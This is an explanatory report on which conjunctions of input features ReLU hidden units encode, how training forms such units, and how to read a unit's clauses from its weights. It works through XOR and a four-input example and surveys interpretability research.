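# Which conjunctions of input features a hidden unit encodes, and how to measure whether it discriminates between classes

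## Hidden units, conjunctions and class discrimination

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A neural network classifier computes its answer in stages, and the stages between the input and the answer are made up of hidden units, or neurons, which each calculate one number for every input. Some hidden units respond only when several properties of the input occur together, such as an unknown sender and a request for money. In logic, a combination joined by AND is called a conjunction. This report covers how to find which conjunctions a hidden unit responds to and how to measure class discrimination, which is how well the unit's activity, or the presence of the conjunction, separates one class from the others.

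### What a unit computes

A unit has one weight for each of its inputs and one further number, the bias. It multiplies every input by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

The sum z then passes through a nonlinear function, and the result is the unit's activation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes several such functions. The simplest, and perhaps the most common, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit "fires" when its activation is above zero.

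In a network with one hidden layer, every hidden unit receives the inputs directly, and the output layer computes weighted sums of the hidden activations. The network has one output per class when there are many classes, but two classes need only a single output, and the classifier predicts class 1 when that output is above zero. In practice, training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce errors on labelled examples.

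A feature is a property of the input that can be present or absent, or vary in strength. In the simplest case, it is one input variable that equals 1 or 0, and we assume for now that all inputs are of this kind.

### How the bias turns an OR into an AND

A unit with two binary inputs and both weights equal to 1 can compute either OR or AND, depending on its bias. The weighted sum of the inputs is 0, 1 or 2, and the unit fires when this sum plus the bias is greater than 0. With a bias of 0, one active input is enough, so the unit computes x1 OR x2. With a bias of −1, one active input only brings the total to 0, so the unit needs both and computes x1 AND x2. Any bias above −1 and up to 0 gives OR, and any bias above −2 and up to −1 gives AND. At −2 the unit never fires.

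The same arithmetic works for n inputs. If all the weights are 1 and the bias is −(m−1), the unit fires when at least m of the n inputs are on. Setting m to 1 gives an OR of all the inputs, and setting m to n gives an AND of all of them. Values in between give neither, but the result can be written as an OR of several ANDs. For example, "at least three of four" is the OR of the four conjunctions of three inputs. A formula of this shape is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), and each conjunction in it is a clause. The formula for "at least five of ten" has 252 clauses, even though the unit only counts how many inputs are on. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) uses similar units in a proof about what gradient training can learn. In that proof, the first stage of training turns some neurons into approximate counters of active literals, where a literal is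 a feature or its negation.

A hidden unit encodes negations with negative weights. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1) fires only when x1 and x2 are on and x3 is off.

All of this is exact only for inputs that are 0 or 1. If inputs can take any value, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is a soft AND. It gives 0.3 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.3, but it gives 0.5 when x1 is 1.5 and x2 is 0, so one unusually strong feature can activate a unit that was meant to require both. Whether a unit computes an AND therefore depends on the range of its inputs as well as on its weights.

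### Why a classifier may need units that combine features

Many rules need no hidden units, because a single unit can compute AND, OR and "at least m of n". A single unit cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), the standard example, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved this in 1969. A unit with weights w1 and w2 and bias b needs w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0 to fire on the patterns 10 and 01. Adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. To not fire on 00 and 11, it needs b ≤ 0 and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, which add to w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. No choice of weights and bias satisfies both. Geometrically, no straight line has 10 and 01 on one side and 00 and 11 on the other.

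Two hidden units are enough to overcome this. Jurafsky and Martin use h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with the output h1 − 2·h2. These are the OR and the AND from above. When one input is on, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the output is 1. When both are on, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. Without the AND unit, the output would be higher for 11 than for 10, when it should be lower. The AND unit is therefore necessary, even though it is active only for 11, where the correct output is 0.

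### The example used throughout

XOR is too small to show much about measurement, so the later sections use a slightly larger case. There are four binary inputs, x1 to x4, and all 16 patterns are equally likely. A pattern belongs to class 1 if

(x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4)

and to class 0 otherwise. Each clause holds for four patterns and both hold for 1111, so class 1 has seven patterns and a base rate of 7/16, or about 44%.

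No single unit can compute this rule either. The patterns 1100 and 0011 are in class 1, while 1010 and 0101 are in class 0. Each input is on exactly once in each pair, so for any choice of weights the two pairs have the same total score. To compute the rule, a unit would need a positive total for the class 1 pair and a total of zero or less for the class 0 pair.

Six hidden units will serve for comparison:

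- P = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) fires when x1 AND x2 holds.
- Q = ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1) fires when x3 AND x4 holds.
- R = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 2) fires when at least three of the four inputs are on.
- S = ReLU(x1 + x3 − 1) fires when x1 AND x3 holds.
- T = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 3) fires only when all four inputs are on.
- U = ReLU(x1 + x2) fires when x1 OR x2 holds.

The classifier takes only P and Q as inputs. Its output is 2P + 2Q − 1, and it predicts class 1 when this is above zero. The table lists every activation for each pattern, with the inputs in the order x1 x2 x3 x4.

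| Pattern | Class | P | Q | R | S | T | U | 2P + 2Q − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0111 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
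| 1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1101 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last column is positive for exactly the seven patterns of class 1, so the classifier makes no errors.

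*Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks* (2015) proves that the decision boundary of any ReLU classifier with one hidden layer can be written as an OR of ANDs (a DNF formula) over hyperplane decisions, which test whether a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. In the example, the output is positive when x1 + x2 > 1.5, or x3 + x4 > 1.5, or x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 > 2.5. On binary inputs the third test is redundant, because any pattern with three or more inputs on includes one of the pairs. The theorem is less helpful for a large network, because the formula ranges over subsets of the hidden units, and the number of subsets doubles with each added unit. The weighted sums also need not correspond to any feature a person would name.

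### Encoding, association and use

It is easy to look at a unit that fires mostly on one class and conclude that the unit "detects" the class and that the classifier relies on it. That runs together three separate questions:

- What does the unit encode? That is, on which inputs does it fire, and what formula over the features describes them?
- Is its activity associated with a class? That is, does it fire more often, or more strongly, on that class than on the others?
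- Does the classifier use it? That is, would the output change if someone switched the unit off, an operation that researchers call ablation?

The answers for P are consistent. It encodes x1 AND x2 and fires only on class 1 inputs, and without it the classifier would misclassify 1100, 1101 and 1110.

Hidden unit S encodes exactly x1 AND x3, a conjunction that does not appear in the class rule. Even so, three of the four patterns on which it fires are in class 1, because x1 and x3 belong to different clauses of the rule, and when both are on, either x2 or x4 is enough to complete a clause. Someone who had only the activations and the labels could easily mistake S for part of the rule, but the classifier gives it no weight.

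R encodes no single conjunction, although it looks more discriminating than S and even P because it fires on five of the seven class 1 patterns and on no patterns from other classes. Describing R takes either a count of inputs or an OR of four three-input clauses, none of which appears in the rule as written. The classifier also does not use R.

The class on which a unit fires also does not determine whether the unit pushes the classifier's output toward or away from that class. Suppose the output were 2P + 2Q − ½R − 1. The classifier would make the same decisions as before on all 16 patterns. R would still fire only on class 1, but its weight would now be negative, so it would push the output away from class 1 each time it fired. Switching R off would change the size of the output on five patterns without changing any decisions.

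These distinctions are harder to see in trained networks, because there is no known rule to compare with. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the units of the image classifier InceptionV1, notes that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that is highly correlated with the object. Treating the second as the first confuses association with encoding. The essay's case that some units detect curves uses images that make the unit fire, drawn curves at controlled angles, the weights coming into the unit, and, as a separate argument, what later units do with its output.

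The inputs that activate a hidden unit can seem unrelated even when its contribution to the output is consistent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a clear example from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron adds the name "John" to the output both in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

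### Units in trained networks

Units much like P, R and S do appear when a network learns its own weights. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained what amounts to a larger version of the four-input example. It had 16 binary inputs, 16 hidden ReLU units, and a rule made of eight two-input ANDs (clauses) joined by OR, with each input in exactly one clause. In every hidden unit with a positive output weight, the two inputs of a clause had almost identical weights and the bias was well below zero, as in the soft AND.

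One hidden unit, however, responded to four different clauses, including x3 AND x11 and x0 AND x4. As a result, it reacted about as strongly to x3 with x11, which is a clause, as to x3 with x4, which is not. On that description, it behaves roughly like R, as a counter over eight inputs, and anyone who tested it on x3 and x4 alone would find a conjunction that is not in the rule, as with S. This is one small network on an artificial task, but it shows that hidden units need not match the rule's clauses one to one, even when the network has two hidden units for every clause.

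A polysemantic unit responds to several features or conjunctions that seem unrelated. Researchers disagree about how common such units are in large networks. Olah and colleagues found units in InceptionV1 that combine features in an understandable way, such as one that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. They also found a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Findings of polysemantic units like this one led many researchers to stop interpreting single units and instead train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a longer list of features with clearer meanings.

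Opinion has recently moved partway back toward treating single hidden units as meaningful features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden units of language models give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks that essay misread its main example of unrelated features packed into the same units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, though he adds that the figure depends on where one sets the threshold for "one thing".

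To test what neurons encode, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons in a related model. A judge given a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which made the test fairly easy. To test which activations the model uses, the same study switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its expert layers, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to this work, allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and tested 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. So even if most single units turn out to be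 readable, explaining one prediction by a large model may still involve a great many of them.

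## How training produces units that detect conjunctions

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, repeatedly changes every weight and bias a little in the direction that reduces the error on labelled examples. The change to a hidden unit's weights depends on which examples already activate the unit. Random initial weights make a unit respond slightly more to one feature, and training can therefore lead it to detect a particular conjunction that includes that feature.

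### The gradient step for one unit

In a network with one hidden layer and two classes, a hidden unit with activation h and output weight a adds a·h to the network's output f. The sigmoid function converts f into a predicted probability of class 1, p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which is 0.5 when f = 0. The label y is 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 0. A common measure of the error on one example is the logistic loss, which is −log p if y = 1 and −log(1 − p) if y = 0.

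The effect of one of the unit's weights on this loss is the product of three rates. The loss changes with the output at rate p − y. The output changes with the unit's activation at rate a. The activation changes with the weight on feature xi at rate xi if the unit is active, and at rate 0 if it is silent. Gradient descent moves the weight against the product of these, so one step gives

change in wi = (η/N) × sum of a × (y − p) × xi, over the examples on which the unit is active

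where N is the number of examples and η is a small positive number, the step size. The bias follows the same formula with xi replaced by 1.

The factor y − p is positive for class 1 examples and negative for class 0, and its magnitude grows as the prediction gets worse. So if the output weight is positive, the weight on a feature rises when, among the examples that activate the unit, the feature occurs with class 1 more often than the network predicts. If the output weight is negative, the feature's weight falls instead. The formula contains the labels but not the rule behind them, so shortcuts in the data and wrong labels change the weights in the same way as the true rule does.

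*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) bases a proof on a similar sum. Each unit has two inputs, which gives four possible input patterns. The gradient's component along a pattern is an average over only the examples with that pattern, so training moves the unit's weights towards patterns that correlate with the label. A finite training set gives only an estimate of this average, and under the proof's bound, halving the tolerated error requires four times as many examples.

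### The first step on the four-input example

Suppose every prediction starts at 0.5 and the training set contains each of the 16 patterns once. Then y − p is +½ on the seven patterns of class 1 and −½ on the nine patterns of class 0. The table gives the first change to a unit with a positive output weight, in multiples of η × a.

| Parameter | Unit active on every pattern | Unit active only when x1 = 1 |
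|---|---|---|
| Weight on x1 | +1/16 | +1/16 |
| Weight on x2 | +1/16 | +2/16 |
| Weight on x3 | +1/16 | +1/16 |
| Weight on x4 | +1/16 | +1/16 |
| Bias | −1/16 | +1/16 |

If the unit is active for every pattern, all four weights rise equally. Each feature is on in eight patterns, five of them in class 1, which gives 5 × ½ − 3 × ½ = 1. The unit moves towards a plain count of the active inputs, like R, and gives both clauses equal weight. Its bias falls only because class 0 is larger. If the network already predicted the base rate of 7/16 for every pattern, the bias would not change.

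If the unit is active only when x1 is on, the weight on x2 rises twice as fast as the weights on x3 and x4. All four patterns with x1 and x2 on are in class 1, but one of the four patterns with x1 and x3 on (1010) is in class 0. A unit that by chance starts out responding to x1 therefore comes to respond to x2, the other input in x1's clause. If the output weight is negative, every sign in the table flips, so the weight on x2 falls fastest and the unit moves towards firing when x1 is on and x2 is off.

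### How the bias becomes negative

The first step raises the bias of the unit that prefers x1, so this step does not yet produce an AND. The bias falls once the network has learned to give higher probabilities to inputs with more features on.

Suppose training has reached a network with two hidden units, U = ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x3 + x4), both with an output weight of 1.79, and an output bias of −3.99. The network's output depends only on how many inputs are on. It predicts class 1 with probability 0.1 when one input is on, 0.4 for two, 0.8 for three and 0.96 for four. It therefore gives the same probability to 1100, which is in class 1, and 1010, which is not.

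U is active on the 12 patterns in which x1 or x2 is on. The sum for the weight on x1 runs over the eight patterns with x1 on:

- 1000 contributes −0.1, and 1001 and 1010 contribute −0.4 each.
- 1100 contributes +0.6.
- 1011, 1101 and 1110 contribute +0.2 each, and 1111 contributes +0.04.

The total is +0.34, and the weight on x2 has the same total. The total is −0.16 for x3 and x4, and −0.36 for the bias, which sums over all 12 patterns. Adding the totals for a pattern's active inputs to the bias total shows how the step changes the unit's response to that pattern. The response to 1100 goes up in proportion to 0.34 + 0.34 − 0.36 = 0.32. On the same scale, the response to 1000 goes down by 0.02 and the response to 1010 by 0.18. The step therefore moves U from an OR towards P, the AND of the same two inputs, and adds small negative weights on the features of the other clause.

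When a falling bias stops a unit from activating on some pattern, that pattern no longer contributes to the unit's updates, so later training steps depend on a different set of examples. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, studied these switches in networks with random, fixed weights and trainable biases. As long as no unit switches on or off for any example, training is an ordinary least-squares fit whose features record which units are active on each example. The share of units that switch shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. At least for this restricted kind of training, a very wide network can fit the labels while its units hardly change what they respond to.

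### Clauses spread over several units

Adler and colleagues trained a 16-unit network on an OR of eight two-feature clauses, and it shows the result of many such steps. The training set had 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six features on, and about half were in class 1. They made 2,000 passes over this set, using the logistic loss and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

After training, each clause was encoded by several units with positive output weights. Six of these units had matching positive weights on x3 and x11, four on x9 and x13, and five on x5 and x12. Adler and colleagues call the set of units that encodes a clause its code. The pattern is regular enough that a simple algorithm can recover the clauses from the weights alone.

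The codes overlap, so a single unit's activation may not distinguish the pair x3 and x4 from the clause x3 AND x11. The output layer can still separate them, because x3 and x4 share two coding units, while x3 and x11 share six. Units with negative output weights cancel much of the remaining error. They tend to have weights of opposite sign on the two features of a clause, so they fire when one is on without the other, as the gradient formula suggests. One of these units has positive weights on both x3 and x4, and it pushes the output strongly towards class 0 when both are on. Its weights on x3 and x11 have opposite signs and largely cancel.

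The mix of classes in the training data affects how many units have positive or negative output weights. An output weight changes by the average of (y − p) × h, and h is never negative, so a class 1 example raises the weight and a class 0 example lowers it, unless h is zero. In other runs, with 90% of the examples in class 1, very few units ended up with negative output weights.

The biases also matched the predictions of the theory of soft ANDs. Over ten runs on rules of this type, the bias of units with positive output weights averaged −0.61. When the rule was the OR of all 16 inputs, the average was 0.008.

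The network had 16 units for eight clauses, enough for each clause to have its own unit, but training did not produce that arrangement. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that gradient descent is more likely to reach an overlapping arrangement and stay there because there are far more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones.

A result from a similar task is evidence against it as a general explanation. Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, also trained networks on ORs of clauses that share no inputs. Their units aligned with single clauses, even though many networks without this property would have fitted the training data perfectly. They used a restricted (convex) type of network and inputs in which every pattern was equally likely. The choice of inputs may matter too. Suppose a unit serves four clauses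 and the active features are drawn at random from 16. The unit receives two features from different clauses on about 60% of inputs when two to six features are on, and on about 95% when every pattern is equally likely.

Readable units can appear without gradient-based training. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard and colleagues (2025) found interpretable features in small discrete networks that they had matched to DNF formulas and trained with a Monte Carlo algorithm, which relies on random sampling.

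### Negated features and conjunctions that signal class 0

When a clause negates a feature, training gives the units that code for the clause a negative weight on that feature. Adler and colleagues trained a network with 32 inputs and 16 hidden units on the OR of two four-feature clauses, one of which was x8 AND x17 AND x20 AND NOT x28. The units that coded for this clause had positive weights on the first three features and a negative weight on x28. The network gave class 1 a probability of 0.9999 for an input with the first three features on and x28 off, and 0.0015 for an input with all four on.

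When the rules were instead an AND of two-feature ORs, Adler and colleagues expected the hidden units to compute the ORs and the output to combine them. But most hidden units had negative output weights and detected pairs in which both features were off. This is logically equivalent, because the rule (x3 OR x11) AND (x9 OR x12) AND … fails exactly when both features in some pair are off. The conjunction "NOT x3 AND NOT x11" therefore guarantees class 0. Searching this network only for combinations of present features that favour class 1 would miss most of what its hidden layer does.

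### How many clauses fit in a layer

Codes can overlap only so much before the network starts to make errors. To find the limit, Adler and colleagues used clauses of four features. Their networks had 32 inputs and hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, and the number of clauses ranged from 2 to 64. They tested ten random formulas for each setting, with 20,000 training examples for each formula. They made the class 0 examples close to class 1 by turning on three of the four features of some clause in each example, plus enough others to bring the total to between four and six. For all three hidden-layer sizes, training errors began to build up when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden units.

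Counting positive weights gives an estimate of how many units can code for each clause. A unit codes for a clause if its output weight and its weights on all four of the clause's features are positive. In the trained networks, about half of the units had positive output weights, and about half of the weights into each unit were positive. The remaining input weights cannot all be positive too, because a unit with only positive weights counts features and cannot distinguish four features of one clause from four features of different clauses. With n hidden units, the n/2 units with positive output weights have about 16 positive input weights each, or 8n in total. Each instance of coding uses four of these weights, so there can be about 2n instances, or 2n/k per clause when there are k clauses.

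When there are as many clauses as units, each clause gets about two coding units, and the trained networks with 32 of each averaged almost exactly two. Errors began once the average dropped below a level between 1.5 and 2. Adler and colleagues saw no sign that the networks had another way to represent the clauses below that level.

The general formula for the count is (units × inputs) / (16 × clauses). The match between clauses and units therefore depends on having 32 inputs, and the same reasoning would give a higher limit for a network with more inputs. Adler and colleagues did not test this, because they kept the number of inputs fixed. Their count also ignores positive weights that serve two clauses at once. Such sharing is more common with two-feature clauses, and networks trained on two-feature clauses could handle many more of them.

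In a network with 32 units and only four clauses, they also tracked when the codes appear. Units with positive weights on all four features of a clause became much more common during the first pass through the data, and their number stopped increasing after the second. The error was still around 55% at about that time and disappeared only later, as the units with negative output weights changed. A typical unit of this second kind ended up with weights like +2, −1, −1 and −1 on the features of a clause and a bias of +1. When the first feature is on, this unit fires unless the other three are also on, so it signals an incomplete clause.

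When a network has several outputs, each with its own rule, the same hidden units have to encode the clauses of all the rules. With 32 units and eight four-feature clauses per output, a network with two outputs got both right on 97.3% of test inputs, and one with three outputs got all three right on 95.05%. With four outputs there were as many clauses as units, and the error rate rose to about a third. Most of the coding units had a large weight to one output and much smaller weights to the others.

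The evidence so far shows only that overlapping codes and errors are correlated. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the overlap causes the errors. They started with a network of eight hidden units that had to detect eight clauses of four features each, and its accuracy on new inputs was 78.7%. They then replaced each unit with two, divided its input weights between them, and removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero parameters the same. After more training, accuracy was 99.4% when the division kept each clause's features together and 88.7% when it was random.

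A random division of 32 inputs into halves keeps a given four-feature clause together in only about one unit in ten, which may be why it helped less. It still helps because it separates clauses from each other much more often than before. Kong and colleagues estimate theoretically that doubling the number of units in this way cuts the expected number of collisions, in which one unit carries two whole clauses, by a factor of about 2⁷ = 128. Extra units alone do not explain the gain, since networks with equally many units and nonzero parameters, but without the strict division of inputs, generally did worse.

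The method also raised accuracy on four image classification tasks, most in networks with few units. But when Kong and colleagues tried to group related inputs on these tasks, the result was no better than dividing the inputs at random, so the groups probably did not capture the real features of the images. All of these networks were small, and the researchers did not test transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

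### A proof for any distribution of inputs

What training produces depends on how often each pattern occurs, so experimental results are hard to generalise. In *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, Daniel Barzilai proves that one training procedure learns a family of rules whatever the distribution of the inputs. Each rule is an OR of m conjunctions, and each conjunction draws on its own block of m² binary inputs. The hidden units for a block receive its inputs and their negations, so exactly m² of these 2m² literals are active on any example.

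The procedure takes a single gradient step on the hidden layer. While computing that step, it adds random noise to the biases, drawn separately for each unit and each example. A unit with a low enough starting bias activates only on examples where the noise raises its bias enough. The proof relies on rare units that have a positive output weight and that the noise activates on a few class 1 examples and no others.

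For such a unit, the sum in the gradient formula has only a few terms, none of them negative, and the procedure uses only the sign of the result. The weight on each literal that is active in at least one of the chosen examples therefore rises by exactly 1, while the weights on the other literals stay near zero, where they started.

A small example shows why this produces a counter. Take a block of four inputs whose conjunction is x1 AND x2, and suppose that the noise activates a unit on 1101 and 1110. Together, these patterns contain every literal except NOT x1 and NOT x2. After the step, the unit sums the active literals among the other six. Four of the eight literals are active on any input, and the sum omits only NOT x1 and NOT x2, so it equals 4 minus the number of x1 and x2 that are off. Apart from a constant, the unit therefore counts how many parts of the conjunction the input violates.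 If the noise had activated the unit on 1101 alone, the unit would also have counted x3 and NOT x4 as violations, although the conjunction doesn't involve the third or fourth input.

A single counter of this kind does not compute an AND. The procedure next freezes the hidden layer and trains only the output weights. Most of the proof shows that a weighted sum of many counters with different starting biases can be close to 1 when an input violates no part of the conjunction and close to 0 when it violates any part, except on a small share of inputs.

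The proof holds for any distribution because of how it selects examples. It starts with the set of all 2m² literals. Whenever a training example satisfies the conjunction but has more than r active literals still in the set, the proof selects that example and removes its active literals from the set. Each selection removes at least r + 1 literals, so there are at most 2m²/(r + 1) selections. The literals that would violate the conjunction always stay in the set because no selected example contains them. When r is about m^(4/3), roughly 2m^(2/3) examples are enough.

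The total training time grows like e^(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A method that only learns weights for a fixed list of features needs a list whose length grows at least like 2^(cm), for some constant c, which is far larger when m is large. Learned conjunction counters therefore have a provable advantage over fixed features.

Much of this is specific to the procedure. The network's wiring already reflects which inputs belong to which conjunction, and the units receive negated copies of the inputs. The hidden layer is trained for one step, using only the sign of the gradient and with noise in the biases, and is then fixed. The number of hidden units must grow roughly like e^(m^(2/3)) because useful units are rare. The networks of Adler and colleagues had none of these properties and still formed units that detect conjunctions, but there is no comparable proof for those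 networks. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary gradient descent without added noise can achieve a similar result.

### When no unit detects the conjunction

Training can also produce a network that computes conjunctions accurately even though none of its hidden units detects one. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to output the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, a total of 4,950 conjunctions. The standard version had 1,000 hidden units, and each example had exactly three inputs on.

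The weights into each hidden unit took only two values, one positive and one negative, in no discernible order. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the hidden units therefore fall into four groups by the signs of their two weights. The table gives the activation in each group with a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other inputs.

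| Inputs | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 01 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single column is an AND. Units with two positive weights respond to either input alone and somewhat more to both. But adding the first and last columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying the result by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is exactly the AND. The output layer computes this combination for every pair, so every hidden unit contributes to every output.

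Other active inputs disturb these values, and the network reduces the disturbance by averaging over many units. Newgas's approximate analysis gives an error variance proportional to s²/d, where s is the number of active inputs and d the number of hidden units. This favours spreading each conjunction across as many units as possible when few inputs are on. The penalty Newgas put on large weights during training also favours spreading. The networks used the same arrangement even when they had enough hidden units to give each pair its own. With ten or more inputs on, they began to learn worse solutions, such as an output roughly proportional to the sum of the two inputs.

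The hidden weights hardly needed training for this. When Newgas fixed them at random values and trained only the output layer, a similar pattern of output weights appeared, and the two-valued weights improved the loss over random ones only by a constant factor. Being able to read a conjunction from a hidden layer with a weighted sum is therefore weak evidence that training shaped any unit to detect it. The task also differs greatly from ordinary classification, because a classifier with a few outputs needs only the conjunctions that help to separate its classes, while this network had to produce all 4,950.

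By the early 1990s, researchers were locating conjunctions in the joint activity of hidden units. Jeffrey Elman showed in 1989 that the hidden activation patterns for words in simple sentences cluster by grammatical role. *Intersecting regions* (Wiles and Ollila, 1992) extended this kind of analysis to networks that had to bind features in a visual scene. Each feature corresponded to a region in the space of all hidden activations, and the networks represented a conjunction of features by the overlap of neighbouring regions.

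## Reading a unit's conjunctions from its weights and bias

If a unit receives the input features directly, its weights and bias determine which conjunctions it detects. Calculating them requires no data, and the result is exact when the inputs are 0 or 1. But a unit with many inputs has a huge number of combinations to check.

### Minimal sets of features

Suppose we know only part of an input, for example that x1 is on and x4 is off. The unit is certain to fire if it would fire even with every unknown feature at its least favourable value, which is off for a feature with a positive weight and on for one with a negative weight. A set of conditions that guarantees firing is minimal if dropping any one of them removes the guarantee. Each minimal set is a clause, which logicians call a prime implicant, and the unit fires exactly when at least one of its clauses holds.

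The search has three steps:

1. Add all the negative weights to the bias. This gives the lowest sum the unit can have.
2. For each feature, take the favourable condition (on for a positive weight, off for a negative one). Meeting that condition raises the lowest sum by the absolute value of the weight.
3. Find the sets of conditions that together raise the sum above zero, and discard any that contain a smaller set that also does so.

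In the unit V = ReLU(4x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 − x4 − 5.5), the sum inside the ReLU is lowest when x4 is on and the other inputs are off, at −5.5 − 1 = −6.5. A set of conditions therefore has to contribute more than 6.5 to activate the unit. The conditions x1, x2, x3 and NOT x4 contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Conditions | Contribution | More than 6.5? |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 7 | yes |
| x1, x3 | 6 | no |
| x1, x3, NOT x4 | 7 | yes |
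| x2, x3, NOT x4 | 6 | no |

The last row shows that nothing works without x1. V therefore encodes

(x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3 AND NOT x4)

and fires on 1010, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111. The formula describes when V fires but not how strongly. Its activation is 0.5 for 1010 and 3.5 for 1110.

The conjunctions a unit encodes depend on its bias as well as its weights. If the bias were −4.5, a set would only have to contribute more than 5.5. Then x1 AND x3 would be enough whatever x4 is, and x2 AND x3 AND NOT x4 would become a third clause.

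### How long the search takes

With n features there are 2^n sets of favourable conditions, which is 16 for V, about a million for 20 features and more than 10^30 for 100. The list of clauses can also be very long. A unit that fires when at least 10 of 20 features are on has 184,756 clauses, and no algorithm can list them all quickly.

Finding one clause is easy, however. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for classifiers that, like a unit, decide by a single weighted sum. The algorithm sorts the conditions by contribution and adds them from the largest down until the total passes the threshold. This finds a clause with as few conditions as possible, in roughly the time it takes to sort the list. For V, it adds 4 and 3 and stops at x1 AND x2.

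The algorithm finds the other clauses by backtracking. It drops a condition it had chosen and continues down the list, but only if the remaining conditions can still reach the threshold. Without x2, V's remaining weights add up to 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which gives the second clause. Without x1, they add up to at most 6, so the search ends. The time between clauses stays short however many there are, so a researcher can stop after the first hundred, and all of them will be correct.

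Marques-Silva and colleagues designed the method to explain the decision on a single input, so it uses only conditions that hold for that input. To get all of a unit's clauses, one can start from the input that gives the unit its largest weighted sum, which is 1110 for V.

### Rules that count features

A count can replace a long list of clauses when many weights are similar. An m-of-n rule is true when at least m of n conditions hold, so "10 of 20" replaces the 184,756 clauses above.

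Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, extracted rules of this kind from networks that they had built from experts' rules and then trained. Their method groups similar weights, trains the network further, removes groups that make no difference to any training example, and then tries to express what is left as counts. According to Alexander and Mozer (1994), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, the result was often still a weighted inequality with several numbers.

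Alexander and Mozer's own method uses only the weights and bias. It compares them with templates, which are the weights and bias of an ideal m-of-n unit. In the template for an m-of-n rule, n of the weights are p, or −p for negated features, and the others are 0. If inputs are coded as −1 and +1, the template's bias is (1 + n − 2m)p.

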